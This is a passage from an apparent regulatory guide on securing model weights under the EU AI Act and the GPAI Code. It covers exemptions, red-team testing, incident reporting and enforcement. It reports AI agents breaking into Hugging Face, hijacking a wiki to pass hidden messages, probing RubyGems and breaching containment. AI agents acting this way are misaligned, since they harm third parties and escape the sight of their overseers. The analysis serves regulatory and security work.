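Commitment 6 also exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are available for free. The better model can have any licence, as long as people can download its weights.

Suppose another company publishes an open model in October 2028, six months after the example developer released its closed one. The developer compares the two models on four tests, each scored out of 100.

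| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82 | 86 |
| Programming | 74 | 79 |
| Writing software exploits | 40 | 45 |
| Planning dangerous biology experiments | 61 | 48 |

The open model averages 64.5 and the developer's model averages 64.25. If "inferior" means worse on average, the developer can stop applying Commitment 6 to its model, even though a terrorist group interested in biology would still have a good reason to steal it.

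At the other extreme, if "inferior" meant worse at everything, a closed model that was slightly better at writing poetry would need full protection forever, even though protecting it would make nobody safer.

The most sensible reading is that the open model must be better at the abilities that create systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and they must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. On this reading, the closed model isn't exempt, because it is better than the open model at biology.

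Appendix 2 has a stricter standard, which signatories use to decide whether a model is as safe as one they have already assessed. Apart from negligible differences, the new model must score no higher than the assessed model on tests of both general ability and the relevant risk. Commitment 6 doesn't adopt this standard, but a provider whose model met it for every systemic risk would have a strong claim to the exemption.

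Two details make the exemption harder to get. The glossary defines each side of the comparison as a single version of a model, so the developer can't combine one open model's exploit score with another's biology score. The developer should also test its own model with the safeguards off, since a thief would remove them. AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models this way when they compared them with Kimi K3.

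Suppose that in January 2029 somebody publishes an open model that beats the closed one on all four tests, and that further tests of manipulation and loss of control give the same result. The developer can then claim the exemption. If it improves its model in February and the biology score rises above the open model's, the new version needs protection again. The exemption may save the developer little in the meantime if both versions run on the same servers. It also applies only to the Code and not to Article 55, though weak protection is easier to call "adequate" under that article for a model that nobody has reason to steal.

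Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised the same question in practice when it arrived in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the evaluator Arena ranked it above Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 for text. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed.

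So by July, Opus 4.8 was arguably inferior to an open model overall. But text rankings are weak evidence of dangerous abilities. In the AISI and CAISI tests, Kimi K3 had 41 chances to exploit flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never gained the ability to run code of its choice, whereas the most capable closed models did so in 20 cases on average. To rely on the exemption for Opus 4.8, Anthropic would need to show that Kimi K3 was better than Opus 4.8 itself on tests like these and in biology.

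### How much time secrecy buys

Open models are on average only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October.

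On these figures, any one set of stolen weights loses most of its value within months. The example developer finishes training in January 2028 and releases its model in April. With a six-month lag between closed and open releases, an equally capable open model appears in October. Someone who steals the weights in January has that capability nine months before the open release, and someone who steals them in July has it three months before. After October, a thief gains little except in areas where the closed model still leads.

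Expensive security can be worth buying even for a lead of six months, because the same guarded buildings, encryption and access controls will also protect the newer model the developer will have by then. The short lead is a better reason to concentrate protection on the newest weights and delete old copies than to spend less overall.

A few months can also matter a great deal to the public. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards. If a stolen model ended up online, defenders would lose all of that time.

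The averages may not hold for the most dangerous abilities. AISI tested only hacking and warned against generalizing to other abilities, so a developer can't use its figures to estimate how long an advantage in biology would last. It also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

However, measuring only ability may overstate the protection that the lag provides, because open models can be much cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's listed prices. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model lacks a necessary skill.

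### China's draft export controls

The open models in these comparisons all come from Chinese companies, so Chinese law affects how long the lag will be. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

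Like the EU's Code, the draft distinguishes between using a model and holding it. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Before a release, an EU provider has to judge whether the public risks are acceptable, wherever the people who download the weights live. A Chinese exporter has to check whether its technology is on an export-control list and, if it is restricted, get permission to export it. A model could meet one set of requirements but not the other. A harmless model trained on sensitive government records might be barred from export, while a model that can provide dangerous biological information might contain nothing on the list. A Chinese company that wanted to publish a model with systemic risk in Europe would have to meet both sets of requirements.

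Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared. If the final rules lead Chinese developers to publish fewer of their best models or publish them later, open models will fall further behind closed ones. Stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer, and fewer closed models would qualify for the exemption in Commitment 6.

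## Testing the protections, documenting them and reporting breaches

A developer that keeps its weights closed needs to know whether its protections work, and must be able to justify its conclusion to the AI Office. In the running example, all the SL3 protections should be working by 15 October 2027, and an outside team should have tested them by then. Appendix 4.5 of the Code, which Zacherl reproduces, lists seven measures for checking security and responding to attacks.

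### What the tests can reveal

| Measure | What it can reveal | What a clean result doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Regular outside security reviews | Missing controls, bad settings, rules that staff ignore | That systems outside the agreed scope are safe |
| Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the network and buildings | A complete route to the weights, and whether anyone notices | That attackers with more time or fewer scruples would fail |
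| Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws | Flaws in systems that face the internet | Anything about internal systems |
| Periodic integrity tests of staff | Employees who break the rules when someone asks them to | That the same people would refuse a large bribe |
| Secure channels for outsiders to report problems | Problems that the company's own monitoring missed | That there are no problems, since outsiders may not know about the channel |
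| Detection tools on all networks and devices | Known signs of attack and unusual behaviour | That nobody is inside, since a careful intruder can look like an administrator |
| A security team that handles alerts and incidents | How fast staff stop a real or simulated attack | That they would be as fast at night or during two attacks at once |

The first three measures apply "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The appendix calls for outside reviews only where a signatory's internal expertise is inadequate. The signatory itself decides whether its expertise is adequate, and a weak security team may not recognise its own shortcomings.

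Red teams are usually much smaller than the attackers they imitate. Four testers hired for three weeks do 12 person-weeks of work. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers a signatory must plan for as roughly ten professionals who spend several months on the operation. In four months they would do about 170 person-weeks of work, 14 times as much. Testers also have to obey the law, so they won't, for example, threaten an engineer's family. The developer can make up some of the difference by giving the testers an ordinary employee's log-in and a plan of the network, which saves them weeks of work and also tests the defences against insiders.

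Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt. An attack that works one time in five would still fail ten times in a row in about 11 percent of cases (0.8^10). The test results also apply only to the systems that existed at the time, so the data centres that start serving customers in April 2028 will need their own tests.

The Code doesn't define "personnel integrity testing". One fairly harmless version is to send 50 requests with obviously bad reasons to the people who approve access to the weights. If they approve four, a thief with a stolen account who makes ten such requests has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.92^10). Offering staff fake bribes would be a more direct test, but it would damage trust and could breach employment law in some countries.

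The two main kinds of detection tools are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on each machine, and intrusion detection systems (IDS), which monitor network traffic. Both produce many false alarms. If they raise 2,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 42 people to check them all. It can tune the tools to raise fewer alerts, but then it may miss a quiet attack. Even when staff read an alert, they may not stop the activity behind it. In June 2026, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but the staff let the test continue.

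A simulated theft tests several protections at once. The developer fills a two-terabyte file with random numbers, registers it as a checkpoint and asks the red team to copy it out of the network. The developer then learns whether an alert appeared, how long somebody took to act on it and how much data had left by then. A thief could compress real weights before sending them, but random numbers don't compress, so the testers should repeat the exercise with a 20-gigabyte file, the size the real weights would be after hundredfold compression.

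Outsiders sometimes find what these measures miss. In 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Companies therefore need an address for such reports and someone who reads them. People who get no answer can also go to the AI Office, which has launched its own complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

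### What the Model Report must say about security

Signatories describe their general approach in a company-wide policy, the Safety and Security Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so a provider can reuse its wording, although METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. The details for each model go into a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the security part of this report describes:

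1. the Security Goal;
2. all the protections in place;
3. how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's report;
4. why each substitute for a measure in Appendix 4 achieves the same objective.

The report also outlines any new protections that the signatory plans for the versions it will develop over the next six months.

The third item takes the most work, because a list of controls doesn't show that they stop anyone. For each attacker named in its security goal, the developer could trace the routes that attacker might use to reach the weights, and give the protections and test results for each route. It should also list the SL3 measures it lacks and what it does instead, which would inform the AI Office much better than simply declaring that it "meets SL3".

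Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer should therefore make sure its contract with a security company lets the AI Office see the findings.

Suppose the example developer keeps its encryption keys in hardware security modules and not on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that Appendix 4.2 specifies. A good entry for this deviation might read:

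> We protect the keys for our weights with hardware security modules instead of storing them on TPMs. Each checkpoint has its own 256-bit key, encrypted by a master key that never leaves the modules, which are at two guarded sites. The modules unlock a checkpoint's key only for a registered server that runs approved software, and two people must agree to any change in these rules. Someone who copies a drive therefore gets no usable key. In September 2027, outside testers with administrator access to a storage server tried for three weeks to obtain the master key and failed. On a serving machine, they copied one checkpoint's key from memory, which a TPM would not have prevented. We have since cut the number of people with such access from 40 to 12, and will test again in March 2028.

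A weak entry might read:

> We use industry-leading key management that meets or exceeds the requirements of Appendix 4.2.

The weak entry could describe almost any company. It doesn't identify the measure the developer replaced, the substitute, or any evidence that the substitute works. The AI Office couldn't tell whether the keys were in protected hardware or a text file. In the longer entry, the developer admits a weakness but gives the AI Office enough information to judge whether the substitution caused it and whether the response is good enough.

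Signatories give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. A full report would be very useful to a thief, so the developer should send it through a secure channel and protect its own copies about as carefully as it protects its network plans.

The signatory should give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may provide an interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the security description under Measure 7.3. The AI Office might therefore not see that description until three weeks after customers start using the model.

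### Updates and the published summary

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A serious incident, a near miss or a red team reaching the weights could provide such grounds. The signatory must share the update within five business days of it being "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having the required internal approvals. A signatory with slow approvals can therefore take longer, although the Code also asks it to finish the update within a reasonable time.

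A signatory also provides an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with a list of changes. The example developer's April 2028 model would need one by October. The Code waives this requirement if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, even if the company's security has. A developer that had moved its weights to a new cloud company might therefore not have to provide a six-monthly update, but it should still check whether the move undermines its original case.

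Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the protections at a high level but leaves out commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker. The entry above might become "we keep master keys in dedicated hardware, and outside testers attacked it in September 2027". Omitting the finding about the serving machine is reasonable because it could show a thief where to start, but the public then has to trust the AI Office to ask about what was left out.

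### Which standards help

**ISO/IEC 27001** is the best-known international standard for information security. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for identifying and treating security risks. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so customer service might be included but not the training cluster. The standard is useful for organising access reviews, supplier contracts and incident handling. It doesn't specify how capable an attacker the protections must withstand, and it doesn't deal specifically with model weights.

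**ETSI's standard** addresses AI security more directly. The UK government intended its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to help create a global standard at ETSI, one of the European standards bodies. The code covers threats that ordinary security standards largely ignore, such as poisoned training data and malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes. ETSI published a specification based on the code in April 2025 and later a European standard, EN 304 223. These documents set a baseline, so a developer could meet them and still be unable to stop a well-funded crime group.

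CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act. By early November 2025 they had announced exceptional measures to speed up this work, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Most of the work is for high-risk AI systems, which have a separate cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. A developer could borrow methods from these standards, but they aren't designed to stop someone stealing a trillion-parameter model.

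None of these standards gives a presumption of conformity with Article 55. Under Article 40, a standard does so only if the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard. The letters "EN" identify a European standard, which isn't necessarily a harmonised one. RAND's report doesn't give a presumption either, but it is the most useful guide of the group for securing weights because it matches each set of protections to a kind of attacker.

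### A theft on the reporting clock

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, and the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

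Suppose that on Thursday 8 June 2028 an analyst at the example developer finds that a serving machine has sent 125 gigabytes to an unknown server. That is the size of the weights after sixteenfold compression.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the developer owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | The developer suspects a theft | Nothing yet, but the five days begin |
| 13 June | Investigators are still working out how the thief got in | Initial report: dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its involvement, the response, and advice to the authorities |
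| 11 July, 8 August, 5 September | The investigation continues | An update at least every four weeks |
| 20 September | The developer has closed the route, replaced its keys and dealt with the remaining risks | Nothing yet, but the 60 days begin |
| 19 November | The case is closed | Final report, which adds the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses |

The five days are probably calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" where those are intended. They run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Since the Code also covers breaches that a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood", the developer shouldn't wait for proof that the 125 gigabytes were weights. It can file on 13 June, state what it doesn't know and correct the report later.

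The drafters clearly meant Measure 9.3 to include theft by a person, since it expressly covers the exfiltration of weights and the glossary's definition covers unauthorised people as well as models. But the wording fits an attack by a model better, because it refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to". When someone steals weights, the model is what was taken rather than the cause of the breach.

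It is harder to say when a theft has been resolved, because the thief still has the weights. The glossary calls for measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so a developer can close a case without recovering the weights. The AI Office might still object if the thief was offering the model for sale at the time.

Other deadlines can come first. If the thief also took customers' personal data, EU data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The Code allows two days when a model's involvement leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. Signatories keep their records of an incident for at least five years.

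A provider that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by these periods, but it still has to report without undue delay. It would find it hard to justify taking two months when signatories report within five days.

### Is a theft without visible harm a "serious incident"?

The duty to report depends on Article 3(49) of the Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers failures of an AI system, and other incidents involving one, if they cause any of four results, whether directly or "indirectly":

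- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A quiet theft of weights does not fit this definition well. The thief copies a file, and the AI system that uses it keeps working normally. The four results may never occur, or they may occur years later in an attack that nobody can trace to the stolen copy.

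The most promising argument for including theft is that it harms property. The weights may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce, and they lose much of their value if a rival gets them. But if an intelligence service uses them secretly, the developer may suffer no measurable loss. On this argument, the Act would clearly cover thefts in which the weights are published, which would become known even without a report, but might not cover spying.

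A developer could also argue from the word "indirectly" that a theft is serious if it is likely to lead to harm later. But the definition refers to an incident that "leads to" harm, not one that could. DLA Piper says industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems under Article 73, not reports under Article 55.

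The better reading of the Code is that signatories have promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including thefts of weights, whether or not the Act alone would require it. The Code gives "a serious cybersecurity breach" its own five-day deadline, with no mention of harm. A signatory could argue that a breach needs reporting only if it also meets the definition in Article 3(49), because under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over other readings of the same terms. But that would make the five-day category largely redundant, since a breach that caused one of the four harms would usually have a deadline already. A company that has not signed the Code has a stronger case for not reporting a breach that caused none of those harms.

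That is a gap in the Act. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) discuss US state laws and argue that model theft should be reportable even without harm. They point out that requiring a company to establish the danger before it reports can defeat the rule's purpose, because the report is supposed to help the authorities work out how dangerous the incident was. The objection is that a lower threshold would produce more reports while the same engineers are trying to stop an intruder. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and the details later, which is roughly how the Code's deadlines already work.

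### Applying the test to the Hugging Face case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition more easily than a silent theft does, because another company suffered damage. Nobody died, and a site that hosts AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure. But the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took private code, and the company had to investigate and repair its systems, which could count as serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, the break-in could also have breached rules that protect fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

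The answer is clearer under the Code, because Measure 9.3 lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests. If it became aware of its models' involvement that day, the initial report was due by 25 July.

The dispute over unreleased models also matters here because an internal research model was mainly responsible. But Arnold and Llerena note that some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The exemption for unreleased models is therefore a weaker defence than it would be if the research model had acted alone. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were discussing whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models still in testing.

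OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But by mid-September it had not filed a formal report about another case, in which its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw there. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this, and that the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly.

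News accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web wrote in September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to go back to the same remarks by Regnier, so the later date doesn't make Euractiv's version more reliable. If OpenAI did file, it may have gone further than the Act required. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to match the takeover of a dormant wiki to any of the four harms.

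A company has some reason to report doubtful cases anyway. The Code recognises that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeated this when it published its template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report can still lead to awkward questions, but the company may also face them if the AI Office first learns of the incident from journalists.

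The Code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the researchers are right about RubyGems, a failed attempt to exploit the flaw could be a near miss. Hennis points out that a signatory may have to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report after a near miss, although the Act never mentions them. Measure 9.2 also calls for data on near misses connected to a serious incident. The developer in the example should therefore record simulated thefts that its staff noticed too late, requests that approvers passed without reading and any unexplained transfer from a serving machine, even if it has nothing to report at the time.

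## Answering regulators in the EU and the United States

In the running example, a thief takes a compressed copy of the weights in June 2028, and the developer sends the AI Office its final report in November. The AI Office might accept the report or ask how one serving machine could send out 125 gigabytes before anyone stopped it. The Office has had the legal power to require an answer since August 2026. The developer may also have to answer to California and New York, whose laws require some of the same things in a different form.

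### Questions and evaluations

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* lets it ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer can reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes. The AI Office can also discuss the problem with the provider in a "structured dialogue" before any formal request.

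If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, requires it to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The article mentions access through APIs and access to source code.

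The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, goes further by letting access extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began.

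An evaluator with an employee's access is one more insider for the security team to guard against. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the evaluator's work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

The developer could offer to stop recording questions and answers but keep counting the data that leaves, as with the outside evaluators under the Code. It could also keep its egress limit, which wouldn't stop an evaluator from questioning the model normally. The words "to the extent necessary" in the rule on logging support such an arrangement, although the Commission decides what access it needs.

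### Corrective measures, restrictions and fines

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request three kinds of measures where they are "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

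The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55, which the first point doesn't cover. If the AI Office decided that too many of the example developer's employees could read the weights, it apparently couldn't use the first point to require the developer to give fewer people access. It would have to evaluate the model, establish a serious concern and then use the second point.

The third point sets no such condition, so the most drastic measure has the fewest written requirements. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to justify withdrawing a model over a weakness the provider could fix in a month. Withdrawal also wouldn't affect a stolen copy.

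A negotiated solution is more likely. If a provider offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The example developer might promise to cut the number of people with direct access from 40 to 12 by March and let an outside team check that it has done so.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This power would be most useful for a model about to launch with badly protected weights.

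Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or does not comply with a measure under Article 93. A provider might not meet this standard if a state stole its model's weights through an unknown vulnerability, but it could well be negligent if it ignored an alert for two weeks.

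### What the provider can insist on

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives to other companies. The authority must explain its reasons and how to challenge them, and it must allow at least ten working days for comments before it takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. According to a recital in Springlex's copy of the Act, these safeguards apply where the Act has no more specific rule.

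Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission's procedural rules limit the reply to 50 pages of no more than 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes that only contain evidence. Three weeks is short for a dispute about the design of a data centre, so a provider should have its evidence in order long before the findings arrive.

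The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents, but its employees can't. If one developer's network plans are in the file on a competitor, the competitor's outside advisers may be able to read them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document when the harm from disclosing it outweighs its value to the defence.

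For an ongoing breach, the Commission has five years from the day the breach ends to impose a fine. If the example developer fixes its weak protections on 1 July 2028, the period runs until July 2033. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, which in this example would end in July 2038. Any time spent in court is added to that limit. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

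The Commission treats an electronic document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". A developer that attaches the thief's software to its answer could therefore miss a deadline, though the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. It is safer to describe the software, give its digital fingerprint and ask how to deliver a sample.

### The first requests

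Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing one. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with security recommendations from outsiders and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Some providers got no security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact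 with them. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

The word "simple" may have a legal meaning here. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but it must issue a formal decision before it can fine one for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and can then fine the company.

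Constantin reports two speeches in which Virkkunen gave more detail. On 9 October, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She also told an interviewer that the Act covers the "whole life cycle" of these models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This is the Commission's position in the dispute over models still in testing.

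OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to answer questions about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report, they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that panel members had contributed some of the questions since their October meeting. The AI Office asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission's statement mentions no fine or formal proceedings, although a Bloomberg report had suggested cases could open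 in December or January.

The request for every case is broader than the duty to report serious incidents. For example, OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' use of the RubyGems software registry, but it would still have to include the episode in its answer if those agents had breached containment.

A provider may also find it hard to know whether its answer is complete. Anthropic, for instance, discovered its own incidents only when it reviewed old test runs. A careful answer would state which records staff searched, which period they covered and which records no longer exist. If another case turns up later, the provider can show that it didn't hide the case.

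### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. The AI Office also has to enforce rules on copyright, AI-generated images and banned uses of AI.

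That is probably enough to read the files. If three specialists spend six weeks on the security case for each of 15 models a year, the work takes 270 person-weeks, or six people working full-time for 45 weeks.

Testing the protections would take far more people. Signatories must plan for attacks by crime groups of ten professionals working for four months, or about 170 person-weeks. Imitating one such attack on each of ten developers would take 1,700 person-weeks, enough to occupy all 38 new staff for a year. The AI Office will therefore depend heavily on outside experts and on tests that the providers commission themselves.

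The AI Office has access to some good experts. The European Commission lists 60 members of the scientific panel, including Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, Maarten Herbosch and Hjalmar Wijk, who have all written about the risks or incidents that the AI Office is now examining. Security at AI providers is one of the panel's fields of expertise. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

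Experts who know a developer's systems well have often worked with the company, so they may be less independent than other candidates. Before appointing someone to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts between that person and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Wijk examined OpenAI's agents on the company's premises in 2026, so the Commission would have to check the terms of that work before choosing him to evaluate OpenAI. A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

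The AI Office also lacks an intelligence service. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If a developer decides that no foreign state is likely to attack it, officials may need classified information from a national agency to show otherwise.

Limited staff at the AI Office weaken the threat of a fine. Suppose a developer could save €50 million by postponing some protections for a year, but risks a €600 million fine if the AI Office finds out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine is €60 million, which exceeds the savings. With a 5 percent chance, it is only €30 million, so the developer gains by postponing. A real calculation would also include damage to the company's reputation and losses from any theft of the weights, but hiring a few more competent inspectors could matter more than raising the maximum fine.

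### Security files as a target

A good answer to the AI Office describes how the protections work and where testers got past them. If ten developers send such answers, a thief who breaks into one official system could learn how to attack all ten.

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, an EU regulator, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed confidential documents about Covid-19 vaccines. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the agency found that someone had altered part of the material.

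Article 78 of the Act addresses this danger by requiring authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it. The procedural rules extend these duties to independent experts and require the Commission to check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. But Article 78 doesn't specify which attackers the authorities' systems should be able to stop, so a developer that has prepared for state attackers could send its test results to a system designed to stop only criminals.

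Distrust of the Commission's security doesn't entitle a provider to refuse to answer, but the provider can write its answer so that a thief would learn less from it. The example developer could refer to its servers by code names, keep the list of their real addresses in-house, and invite officials to study the network plan on its premises. Before sending its most sensitive test results, it could ask the AI Office to agree on a secure delivery method. The Code's ban on redacting the Model Report doesn't prevent any of this, since a report can fully explain how a protection works without including a server's address.

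The provider should also mark the secrets in a document as confidential when the Commission asks it to identify them. If it does not, the Commission may assume the document contains none. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, the provider has only one week to object before disclosure.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. The Canadian firm from the earlier example used 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far below California's threshold. Most of the law's requirements apply only to "large" developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

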